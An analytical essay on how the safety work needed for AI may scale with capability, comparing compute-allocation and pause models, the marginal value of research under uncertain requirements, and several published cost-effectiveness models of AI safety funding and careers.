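The rate of safety learning is one when a laboratory spends the usual 5% of its compute on safety. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns by studying the models it has released. Doubling the share to 10% raises the rate by only about a fifth, and putting all compute into safety raises it to 2.74 times the usual rate.

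In Gan's paper on compute allocation, the early, customer-funded safety plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is instead 25%, the plan lowers it to 14%, and if it is 5%, to 2.6%. The plan removes about half of the total hazard in each case because Gan scales the danger up or down and leaves the productivity of safety research unchanged. The model therefore provides no evidence on whether 75% or 5% is the better starting point, and Gan describes the results as implications of risk judgments, not as estimates. The proportion removed depends more on how much the pause is assumed to reduce the risk. The same kind of plan would leave the probability at 58% if the pause lowered it from 75% only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

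### When safety knowledge goes out of date

Gan's baseline assumption that safety knowledge stays fully useful for stronger models is generous. An appendix to the compute paper and the timing analysis in *Risk Ceilings* relax it by letting knowledge lose value as capability advances:

change in S per month = learning − d × speed × S

With d equal to 0.69, half of any early knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff. This decay is a smooth version of the transfer fraction in the step model. It depends on capability gained, not time elapsed, so existing knowledge loses no value during a pause.

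The extra term turns safety into a moving target. In the baseline, knowledge grows without limit if a laboratory keeps working. With the loss, steady work at a steady pace of development brings S towards

learning / (d × speed)

and no further. As an illustration, suppose capability kept rising at its average full-speed pace, beyond the end of Gan's scenario if necessary. A 5% safety share could then never build up more than about 2.2 units of knowledge, so the hazard would stay above a tenth of its unprotected level. If the unprotected danger kept growing, that share would eventually fail however long the laboratory kept it up. Only faster learning or slower development would raise the limit.

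The loss matters a lot even within the takeoff. The table compares full speed with a fixed plan that devotes 14.5% of compute to safety, which customers pay for.

| What happens to safety research | Catastrophe at full speed | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge keeps its full value | 75% | 58% |
| Half of early knowledge is lost | 87% | 77% |
| Half is lost, and research is half as productive on average over the takeoff but improves with capability | 97% | 94% |

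With half of the early knowledge lost, the plan removes about 29% of the total hazard, compared with 37% in the baseline. Gan holds the underlying danger fixed across these cases, so the risk at full speed rises too. The choice of plan hardly changes, though. When Gan adds only the loss of knowledge, none of the other constant divisions of compute tested at the same maximum cost to customers does better. A laboratory can therefore be much too optimistic about its safety and still have chosen a sensible budget.

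The loss does change when a pause is most useful. Gan considers a 12-month pause in capability research, with the freed compute going to safety. If safety knowledge keeps its value, the pause works best at the start, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the knowledge loses half its value, the pause works best about two months in, and the probability of catastrophe is then about 31%. If safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end, the best start moves to month nine, because later work on stronger models achieves more and has less time to become obsolete. The probability of catastrophe with that pause is 27%.

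Decay also makes the hazard ceiling much harder to meet. In the baseline, an immediate pause of this kind would have to last 17.2 months to keep all later hazard under the ceiling. If half the knowledge were lost, it would have to last 35.5 months, even if research became three times as productive. Both are longer than the 12 months the regulator allows.

### Who should pay for safety compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means they lose some services now, but it doesn't delay new models. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability level. In Gan's baseline, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces total hazard by 25% more than one taken from customers. But it also delays better models and the end of the takeoff, when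 the compute used for capability research becomes available for other purposes.

The answer depends on how much of that compute customers could use. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5% of all compute. If customers could use 95% after the takeoff, they would lose a lot from a delay, and would lose less by giving up compute for safety now. If they could use no more than the 45% they already have, they would lose little from a delay, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research as well.

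Several assumptions can reverse this. In the table, "either way" means the answer is the same whether customers could use all the freed compute or none of it.

| Change to the baseline | Break-even point | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on customers |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97% | Capability research, either way |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% | Customers, either way |
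| Extra services lose value faster as customers get more | 240% | Capability research, either way |
| Extra services lose value more slowly | 43% | Customers, either way |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services during the takeoff, not 11.5% | 107% | Capability research, either way |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% | Customers, either way |

Slower development gives knowledge more time to grow but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. When safety research achieves little, the longer exposure matters more, which explains the last row. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that only held down capability research would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario. The break-even point barely moves if the takeoff is longer or shorter, or if danger continues after it ends.

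Gan applies the rule to Anthropic, whose accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. If all of that went to capability research, the share would exceed the 64% at which capability research should pay in either case. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on capability research could be lower.

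The analysis so far assumes one laboratory that follows a regulator's plan. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories in the same takeoff. Each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, but keeps the commercial advantage of arriving first. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, lowers it to 4% by stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 69. The limit's advantage over the compute requirement depends on safety knowledge accumulating for almost six years without losing any of its value.

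## How much does the assumption change the value of extra research?

The value of one more unit of safety research depends on the growth exponent q, how much work the field will have done and how uncertain the requirement is. In a hypothetical example that separates these effects, capability rises from C = 1, today's systems, to C = 100, where the safety work required is R1 × 100^q. That is R1 if q is zero, 100 × R1 if q is one and 10,000 × R1 if q is two. By then the field will have done either 10 or 1,000 units of safety work. Nobody knows R1, and the extra work doesn't affect capability.

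### When the exponent makes no difference

Suppose someone has a log-uniform belief that R1 lies between 0.003 and 3,000 units. Raising q multiplies both limits by the same amount, so the ratio between them, b/a, is always a million. The formula for a fixed threshold then gives the same marginal value for every exponent:

marginal value = 1 / (S × ln(b/a))

With 1,000 units done, that is 1 / (1,000 × 13.8), or 0.0072 percentage points.

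| Work done (S) | q | Range of the requirement | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.003 to 3,000 | 59% | 0.72 points |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 to 300,000 | 25% | 0.72 points |
| 10 | 2 | 30 to 30 million | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.003 to 3,000 | 92% | 0.0072 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 to 300,000 | 59% | 0.0072 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 30 to 30 million | 25% | 0.0072 points |

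Two funders who expect the field to do 1,000 units of work can value the next unit equally even if one thinks the requirement is fixed and puts the chance of success at 92%, while the other thinks it grows with the square of capability and puts the chance at 25%. This is because the requirement is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the amount of work, so it doesn't matter which doubling the field has reached.

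The exponent, q, matters only when it takes S outside the range. With 10 units done and q = 2, the requirement is at least 30 units, so the eleventh unit can't complete it. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt included a separate factor, θ, for whether a problem is currently in a range where success is plausible. It can reduce a problem's tractability to almost nothing, as with sending people to other stars. Under a log-uniform belief, q affects the value of research only through θ.

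### A bell-shaped belief

Few people would think that R1 is as likely to be 3,000 units as 3 but cannot be 3,001. A normal distribution over the logarithm of R1 avoids such sudden cutoffs. With a median of 3 units and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, it gives about a 68% chance that R1 is between 0.3 and 30 units.

With a proportional requirement (q = 1), the median requirement at C = 100 is 300 units. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 300 is 2.477, so 10 units of work is 1.477 standard deviations below the median. The chance of success is the share of a normal distribution below that point, which is 7.0%.

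The height of the bell at that point gives the value of more work:

0.3989 × e^(−1.477² / 2) = 0.134 per order of magnitude

At S = 10, one unit is 1 / (10 × ln 10) = 0.0434 orders of magnitude. Multiplying this by 0.134 gives 0.0058, or 0.58 percentage points. The same steps give the other five cases.

| Work done (S) | q | Median requirement | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
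| 10 | 0 | 3 | 70% | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1 | 300 | 7% | 0.58 points |
| 10 | 2 | 30,000 | 0.03% | 0.004 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 99% | 0.0007 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 70% | 0.015 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 30,000 | 7% | 0.006 points |

With 10 units of work done, extra work is worth about 370 times as much under a fixed requirement as under one that grows with the square of capability. With 1,000 units done, extra work is worth least under the fixed requirement, about a twentieth of what it is worth under a proportional one.

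### Why the ranking changes

Extra research is worth most when it is uncertain whether the field will meet the requirement. With 10 units of research done, the field has a good chance of meeting a fixed requirement but is far short of the fastest-growing one. With 1,000 units done, it has almost certainly met a fixed requirement, so more work adds little. Under a faster-growing requirement, success is still uncertain at that point, so another unit is worth more.

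In this example, the next unit of work is worth most under the fixed requirement if the field will do fewer than 30 units, under the proportional requirement if it will do between 30 and 3,000, and under the steepest requirement if it will do more than 3,000. Above 300 units, it is worth least under the fixed requirement. These thresholds depend on C. If capability rose only tenfold, a growth exponent of two would raise the requirement as much as an exponent of one does here.

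Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) has a simple formula for the effect of doubt. Forethought, a research organisation, wanted to know how easily anyone could change humanity's chance of a very good future. In its model, each unit of effort adds a fixed amount, α, to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the chance of success is p, one more unit raises it by

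α × p × (1 − p)

The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same effort therefore changes p about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme.

The formula also applies to an uncertain requirement if the belief about its logarithm follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. In that case α is inversely proportional to S. One more unit therefore adds 1.5 percentage points in one row of the table and 0.015 in another, although the chance of success is 70% in both, because the second row has a hundred times as much existing work and each new unit is a hundredth as large relative to it.

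With a logistic belief of the same width, doubling the work multiplies the odds of success by about 1.7 whatever q is. For a field that has done 10 units, doubling the work raises the chance of success from 72% to 82% under a fixed requirement, but only from 0.18% to 0.31% when q is two. People who disagree about q could therefore agree on how much a project improves the odds but would still disagree about how many percentage points it adds, which a funder needs to know to compare alignment with other causes.

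The value of the next unit of work can also be a poor guide to the value of a large programme. When q is two, the gain from one more unit doubles from 0.004 percentage points at 10 units of work to 0.008 at about 150, then falls to 0.006 at 1,000. The gain rises at first because early work brings the field closer to the range where success is plausible, which makes later work more valuable. Going from 10 to 1,000 units raises the chance of success from 0.03% to 7%, an average of 0.007 percentage points per unit. A funder who judged the programme by its first unit would underestimate its value by about 40%.

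### Where the curves agree

All three curves in the example give the same requirement at C = 1. That choice accounts for much of the 370-fold difference. If they agreed at C = 10 instead, with a median requirement of 30 units there, the proportional curve wouldn't change, but the other two would be closer to it at C = 100.

| Where the curves agree | S | Gain, q = 0 | Gain, q = 1 | Gain, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
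| C = 1 | 10 | 1.51 points | 0.58 | 0.004 |
| C = 10 | 10 | 1.55 points | 0.58 | 0.081 |
| C = 100 | 10 | 0.58 points | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C = 1 | 1,000 | 0.0007 points | 0.0151 | 0.0058 |
| C = 10 | 1,000 | 0.0054 points | 0.0151 | 0.0155 |
| C = 100 | 1,000 | 0.0151 points | 0.0151 | 0.0151 |

If the curves agree at C = 10, the difference at 10 units of work shrinks from 370-fold to 19-fold. At 1,000 units, the steepest requirement now gives extra research the highest value, by a slight margin. If the curves agree at C = 100, the exponent has no effect on the value of research aimed at that level.

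Economists have a similar problem with a family of formulas for how output depends on labour and capital. One parameter, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one input can replace the other. To compare different elasticities, economists often "normalise" the formulas so that they agree at a baseline. Temple (2012) accepts normalisation for fitting the formulas to data, but considers it problematic for isolating the theoretical effect of changing the elasticity. Similarly, the 370-fold difference is the combined effect of changing q and holding the requirement at C = 1 constant.

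The curves should meet at the capability level where the analyst has evidence. Making them meet at C = 1 makes sense for someone who knows roughly how much work today's systems need and extrapolates from there. Someone who starts from a judgement about far stronger systems, such as a 30% chance of catastrophe at C = 100, has in effect made the curves meet at that level. Changing the exponent q then changes only what that person should believe about systems weaker or stronger than that. If two people share the 30% estimate and the same uncertainty about the requirement at C = 100, they can't use different exponents to justify different values for the next unit of work.

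### The tails of the belief

With 10 units of work and q = 2, the field is about 3.5 standard deviations below the median requirement, so the value of extra research depends on the believed probability that alignment is far easier than expected. The table changes only the shape of the belief, keeping the median R1 at 3 units and the work done at 10.

| Belief about log R1 | Gain, q = 0 | Gain, q = 2 | Ratio |
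|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation of half an order of magnitude | 2.0 points | about 10^−10 points | 18 billion |
| Normal, one order of magnitude | 1.5 points | 0.004 points | 370 |
| Logistic, one order of magnitude | 1.6 points | 0.014 points | 110 |
| 90% normal with one order of magnitude, 10% log-uniform over 12 orders | 1.4 points | 0.040 points | 35 |
| Normal, two orders of magnitude | 0.84 points | 0.19 points | 4.4 |

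Doubling the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to two cuts the ratio from 370 to 4.4. Giving even 10% probability to near-total ignorance cuts it to 35. Almost all the difference comes from the tail of the distribution. The gain under a fixed requirement changes by less than a factor of three across the table, because 10 units is near the middle of the distribution in that case.

The same pattern shows where the log-uniform shortcut is safe. Cotton-Barratt drew a flat box over a bell-shaped belief and judged that the box was rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two in the central range. A box with the same standard deviation as the bell stays within a factor of two up to about 1.4 standard deviations from the middle, but outside the box the estimated value of research drops to zero. In a later essay, he asked what difference a log-normal belief, the bell-shaped belief used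 here, would make. It makes little difference near the middle but a lot when a steep requirement puts the field in the tail.

It is hard to say how wide the belief should be. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares AI safety with earlier projects, using rough estimates from language models. Making steam engines reasonably safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, while the Apollo Moon programme and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million. The essay argues that AI safety is probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than Apollo. A belief that gave the range between them a 68% probability, and was centred on its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude. But the essay doesn't rule out a problem that needs a conceptual breakthrough, which more person-years might not provide, so the belief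 should have a heavier tail on the difficult side.

The comparison is about the total difficulty of alignment, so it is more direct evidence about R(C) at high capability than about R1. An analyst who used it to estimate R1 and then multiplied by C^q might count the difficulty of aligning stronger systems twice.

The amount of work already done, S, is uncertain too. The essay's range for AI safety work so far is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, depending on whom one counts and how. Only the ratio of work done to work required affects the chance of success, so uncertainty about S widens the belief in the same way as uncertainty about R1. If that range covers one standard deviation on either side of its midpoint, including it raises a standard deviation of 1 to about 1.09.

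### When the exponent is unknown

Someone unsure about q should work out the value of research for each exponent and average the results, weighted by how likely each exponent is:

average marginal value = w0 × V0 + w1 × V1 + w2 × V2

Here V0, V1 and V2 are the marginal values when q is zero, one and two, and w0, w1 and w2 are the probabilities of those exponents. With equal probabilities and 10 units of work, the expected marginal value is (1.51 + 0.58 + 0.004) / 3, or 0.70 points.

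Averaging the exponents first and doing one calculation with q = 1 gives the wrong result. The table shows the error in the original example, where the curves agree at C = 1.

| Work done | Chance of success: results averaged | Chance of success: q averaged first | Gain: results averaged | Gain: q averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 7% | 0.70 points | 0.58 points |
| 1,000 | 59% | 70% | 0.0072 points | 0.0151 points |

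With 10 units of work, averaging q before calculating makes success look much less likely than it is, and with 1,000 units it doubles the apparent value of more work. The error is larger for someone who thinks q is either zero or two, with equal probability. At 100 units, the next unit adds 0.054 points in one case and 0.008 in the other, an average of 0.031. Using the average, q = 1, gives 0.155, which is five times too much, because the field would be close to meeting a proportional requirement, which this person has ruled out.

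Averaging the requirements doesn't work either. The mean of the three median requirements is about 10,100 units, so a field that has done 1,000 units of work would seem likely to fail, even though its average chance of success is 59%.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, found the same problem with uncertain interest rates. Economists use a discount factor to convert a future benefit into its value today. Suppose the rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Discounted at the average rate of 4%, a dollar received in 200 years is worth about 0.03 cents today. Averaging the two discount factors instead gives about 6.8 cents, 200 times as much. The 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the result is close to half the value at 1%. As the period gets longer, the lowest possible rate determines how quickly the value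 declines.

The growth exponent q can act in a similar way, because as the requirement rises with C^q, each unit of work covers a smaller fraction of it. Suppose capability reaches 10,000, the field has done 10 units of work, and the three exponents are equally likely. The average marginal value is then about 0.5 points, more than 120 times the value calculated from the average q, and the fixed case accounts for more than 99% of it. A field that expects to do little work before AI becomes very powerful should therefore choose projects mainly for how useful they would be if the requirement is fixed, even if it thinks the fixed case has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

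But the comparison with discounting holds only when effort is scarce. When more work has been done, a higher q can make safety work more valuable, whereas a higher interest rate always makes a future dollar worth less today. With C = 100 and 1,000 units done, the proportional case accounts for 70% of the average value, the steepest case for 27% and the fixed case for 3%. In that situation, the funder should choose projects suited to a world where the requirement grows.

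Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average can cause much bigger errors. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example in which the chance of intelligent life arising around a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion other stars, the chance that none has intelligent life is then about 4 × 10^−44. Letting each factor vary over its full range raises that chance to 21%, because several factors can be small at once. An analyst who uses a single best guess for each of R1 and q makes the same kind of mistake. With R1 fixed at 3 and q at one, the requirement at C = 100 is exactly 300 units, and the eleventh unit of work has no value.

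Uncertainty about q also makes a given overall chance of success harder to change. Forethought compares two votes on a city bill, each with even odds. In one, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor's mind is probably made up and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. Lobbying the council does more good in the undecided case. If an analyst's average chance of success across the possible cases is p̄, the average of p × (1 − p) is

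p̄ × (1 − p̄) − variance of p

With 10 units of work, the chance of success is 70%, 7% or 0.03%, depending on the exponent, for an average of 26%. If a single known exponent gave a 26% chance, the next unit of work would add 1.4 percentage points. Averaged across the three exponents, it adds 0.70 points, half as much. Forethought estimates that the reduction is about 60% for humanity's chance of a very good future, though it considers this estimate extremely uncertain.

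These averages assume that S is the same whatever the value of q. In practice, governments and companies might do more safety work if they see the requirement rising. Suppose they respond enough that the field does 10 units if q is zero, 1,000 if q is one and 100,000 if q is two. The chance of success is then 70% in every case, but the next unit adds 1.5 points in the first case, 0.015 in the second and 0.00015 in the third. The average is 0.51 points, and the fixed case accounts for 99% of it. When choosing projects, a funder who expects this response should give the fixed case even more weight than a funder who expects 10 units of work whatever happens.

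## What do published cost-effectiveness models assume?

Few people who publish estimates of the value of AI safety work discuss how the work required changes with capability, so readers have to infer the assumption from the formulas. The published models range from career calculators to an economic model of national spending.

### One more career

The microdoom model estimates how much one more person in AI safety lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million cut in that probability. In the main version, a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and returns are logarithmic. With n people in the field, this formula reproduces the result:

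risk reduction = 20 points × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001)

In the logarithmic version, the next person to join a field of 350 averts about 49 microdooms. In a linear version, where growth from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, that person averts only 10 microdooms. If the problem were harder and the ideal workforce were ten times larger, the logarithmic version would still give 41 microdooms per career, but the linear version would give 1.

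A third version assumes that the present 350 people already cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of the benefit. The median person then averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. This mean is consistent with the figure of 49 for the next person, because the logarithmic formula has diminishing returns. It implies that the first 350 people averted about 290 microdooms each and that the next person averts a sixth as much.

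The average researcher's contribution is easily confused with that of one additional researcher. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, found only one earlier estimate of the value of a safety career, by Jordan Taylor in 2022. Taylor assumed the field had a 10% chance of averting disaster in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could matter, and divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution. A field of 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that a field of 1,000 has, so the second 500 would add less than the first. The commenter proposed spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative effort, with each doubling cutting the risk by perhaps 5% to 10%. Taylor instead added a correction in which each additional researcher's contribution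 shrinks exponentially as the field grows.

In an invented example, 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster and 500 would have a 7% chance. The average contribution is 0.01 percentage points per researcher. The next researcher would add 0.0043 points if returns are logarithmic and 0.0038 if they decline exponentially, so the average is more than twice the next researcher's contribution in both cases. The choice between the two assumptions matters more for a large expansion, since a second thousand researchers would add 3 points with logarithmic returns but only 1.8 with exponentially declining returns.

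Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, adopted the commenter's rule with a 5% cut in risk per doubling. A new graduate who works for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrives contributes about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years to a field total of roughly 15,000:

relative cut in risk = 5% × 1.7 / (15,000 × ln 2)

That is about 8 parts in a million. Hazem multiplies it by a 0.75% probability of catastrophe and by 30%, the assumed share of the work that nobody else would have done, which leaves about 0.02 microdooms. Because about 90 billion present and future people are at stake, Hazem still values the career as highly as donating $5.1 million a year to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

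The 0.75% was an error. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. The correct figure would make the career 33 times as valuable. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

If each doubling of total safety work cuts the risk by 5%, the remaining risk is proportional to S^(−0.074), and the field would have to double its total work more than 13 times to halve the risk. This is equivalent to believing that the threshold is fixed and that its value follows a Pareto distribution with a very heavy tail. In Hazem's model, the arrival of artificial general intelligence ends the career and lowers the value of the GiveWell donations used for comparison, but capability doesn't change how much safety work is needed. The microdoom model is harder to classify because it counts people rather than accumulated work.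 If the field must keep 100,000 people employed for as long as AI improves, the total work required grows with time, not with capability.

### A price for solving alignment

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) assumes that alignment is solved if total investment exceeds a threshold between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that the threshold is above about $32 billion. In the model, investment has a 12% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale on each side of $32 billion, 12% corresponds to total spending of about $5.2 billion.

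Dickens built the model to compare general alignment work with work on making an aligned AI good for animals. The comparison is a product of four inputs:

relative progress per dollar = cost ratio × field-building multiplier × chance that alignment is solved × chance that aligned AI is not good for animals by default

One published model assumes that solving general alignment costs 3 to 30 times as much as solving the animal problem, and that each dollar spent on the animal problem leads to enough later work to be worth 1 to 10 dollars. It sets the two probabilities at 12% and 30%. These assumptions give a mean ratio of 1.7 in favour of the animal work, with a 90% range from 0.22 to 5.1.

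The absolute cost of alignment cancels out of the cost ratio, and Dickens notes that it has no effect on the output. But the 12% chance of solving alignment still depends on it. If the requirement is proportional to capability, and AI is twice as capable at the critical time as Dickens had in mind, both problems cost twice as much and the cost ratio stays the same. With spending still at $5.2 billion, the chance of solving alignment falls from 12% to 7%, and the advantage of the animal work falls from 1.7 to about 1.0. If capability is ten times as high, the minimum cost of alignment is $10 billion, so the chance of success is zero. The animal work is then worthless, because it helps only if someone solves alignment. The original result holds only if spending on alignment grows as fast as capability.

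Dickens also values a dollar by the share of the total cost it covers, so doubling the cost of alignment halves the value of a dollar spent on it. Under the threshold belief that produces the 12%, doubling the cost leaves the value of the next dollar unchanged within the range. The model therefore uses one assumption about difficulty to calculate the chance of success and another to calculate the value of spending.

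### A race between two dates

Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, measured the required safety work in calendar time. Froolow started from a 2021 model by Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires several steps to go wrong, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Froolow gave each step a duration and added two events that could happen first, a solution to alignment and an unrelated catastrophe. In this version, AI destroys humanity's prospects only if all the steps are completed before either event occurs.

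The dates came from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always be solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come first. Froolow ran thousands of simulations with dates drawn from the individual answers, and the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that decrease was offset by a higher probability of other disasters.

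In this model, alignment is a single discovery that permanently reduces the risk of losing control to zero. The timing of that discovery doesn't depend on AI capability or funding. Delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have extra decades to work on a problem that doesn't get harder. The model can't be used to estimate the value of adding a researcher, and Froolow acknowledges that nobody knows whether time, money or expertise is the limiting factor.

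In an exploratory version of the model, the alignment requirement has two levels and steps up when people hand power to AI. Before then, a reliable test for misalignment is enough, because governments could use it to ban unsafe systems. Afterwards, people need a way to defeat AI systems that already have power. Catastrophe was considerably less likely in this version than in the main one, because the main version required a perfect solution from the start.

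### Spending as a share of GDP

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a society should spend on safety if it counts only the people alive today. If x is the share of GDP spent each year until the danger passes, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. In the baseline, δ0 is 1% and φ is one half, so risk falls towards 0.5% as spending rises but never below it. The period lasts ten years, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, which makes α about 6.9.

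Jones weighs the benefit of reducing the risk against lost consumption, valuing an American life at $10 million, a conventional figure in US policy. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5%. In 10 million simulations with uncertain inputs, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was small and hard to reduce.

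The formula is equivalent to an uncertain spending threshold, though it doesn't state one explicitly. There is a 50% chance that no amount of spending is enough. Otherwise, the amount needed follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1.4 years' GDP. AI capability affects neither the 50% chance nor the distribution.

The table shows what happens in the baseline if the spending needed for a given cut in avoidable risk is instead proportional to capability. In the middle column, only this required spending rises. In the last column, the initial risk also rises in proportion to capability.

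| Capability at the critical time | Best share of GDP if only the cost rises | Best share if the initial risk rises too |
|---|---|---|
| As in the baseline | 16% | 16% |
| 2 times as high | 13% | 25% |
| 5 times as high | 0% | 37% |
| 10 times as high | 0% | 43% |

If greater capability raises only the cost of reducing risk, spending stops being worthwhile once capability is about 4.2 times the baseline, because even the first dollar then removes too little risk. If stronger AI is also more dangerous, society should spend far more. A proportional requirement can therefore raise or lower the spending Jones recommends, depending on whether the initial risk, δ0, already describes the stronger systems. His simulations cover part of this uncertainty by letting the effectiveness of spending fall almost to zero and the initial risk vary between 0% and 2%. But he draws the two independently, whereas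 growing capability would change both at once.

### Models without a requirement

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into AI safety. They estimate how many quality-adjusted research-years a programme adds. One research-year is a year of a research scientist's work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail), adjusted for the researcher's seniority and ability and for the relevance of the topic. The formula is

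cost-effectiveness = (research-years with the programme − research-years without it) / cost

A student group costing $350,000 added an estimated 50 research-years, or about 140 per million dollars. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, added an estimated 3,300 per million. Estimates for past programmes ranged from 4.7 to 29,000 research-years per million dollars.

The models do not convert research-years into reductions in risk, since this would need strong assumptions about how research affects the outcome. They therefore specify no safety work requirement, whether fixed, proportional or faster-growing. However, the question of how the work required depends on AI capability still affects the choice of discount rate. By default, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because early researchers can shape a fast-growing field. At that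 rate, a research-year today is worth about six research-years in eight years' time, roughly when an undergraduate recruit might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the most useful safety work must wait for more advanced models might instead value research 20% more with each year of delay. A research-year today would then be worth only 0.23 of one in eight years. The two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of training students relative to supporting today's professionals. Much of that disagreement is about how well today's methods will transfer to stronger systems.

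The 2023 model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, also takes the effect of safety work as an input. It assumes that a project raises or lowers the yearly risk of extinction by some proportion for a few decades. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the default values for a small AI project are a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. When users allow for a very long future, the estimated value can switch between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations per run.

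Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a 2026 model that distributes a budget among funds, including one for AI safety, in steps of $2 million. Each time a fund receives money, the value of its next dollar falls according to that fund's diminishing-returns factor, which depends on funding and not on AI capability. Users can also enter a multiplier for how advanced AI will change a fund's effectiveness. Someone who expects present safety methods to become obsolete could set it below one, but the model provides no way to derive the number.

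Attitudes to risk have a larger effect here than any plausible growth exponent. In a worked example from Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the AI fund scores about 10^30 when the donor maximises expected value, but its score is negative when the donor gives little weight to the most optimistic outcomes. A higher exponent can make safety work worthless, but not harmful unless the work also advances capability.

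### When a comparison is enough

Modellers can reply that they only want to compare options. The Center for AI Safety's modellers offered their figures as a starting point for discussion, and Rethink Priorities argues that people's unstated models are probably no better than explicit ones. Froolow argues that a model has to suit its question and that extra detail introduces new errors.

Omitting a factor is defensible when it affects every option equally. In the Center for AI Safety's models, an undergraduate stipend programme produces 340 research-years per million dollars, about 2.4 times the figure for the student group. Both programmes produce researchers at about the same time. If those researchers also work on similar topics, a research-year has the same effect on risk in both programmes, so the ratio holds whether the safety work required is fixed or growing.

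The defence fails when the options produce work at different times, as the 26-fold disagreement over students and professionals shows. It also fails when AI safety work is compared with something outside the field, as in Hazem's comparison with GiveWell donations, because the size of the effect on risk no longer cancels out. Dickens's model is an intermediate case, since both options concern AI but one is useful only if the other succeeds.

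Work that speeds up AI is another exception. Commenting on Hazem's model, Dickens said its biggest omission was the possibility of net harm, and argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so accelerated its development. If the requirement grows with capability, research that accelerates AI also increases the amount of safety work needed, so two projects that add the same number of research-years could have opposite effects on risk.

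### Are most models fixed by default?

None of the nine models, in its main version, makes the required safety work depend on capability. Six imply a fixed requirement, either as an explicit threshold or as a curve equivalent to an uncertain threshold. The other three have no requirement at all, and their results are compatible with any growth exponent if users choose suitable inputs.

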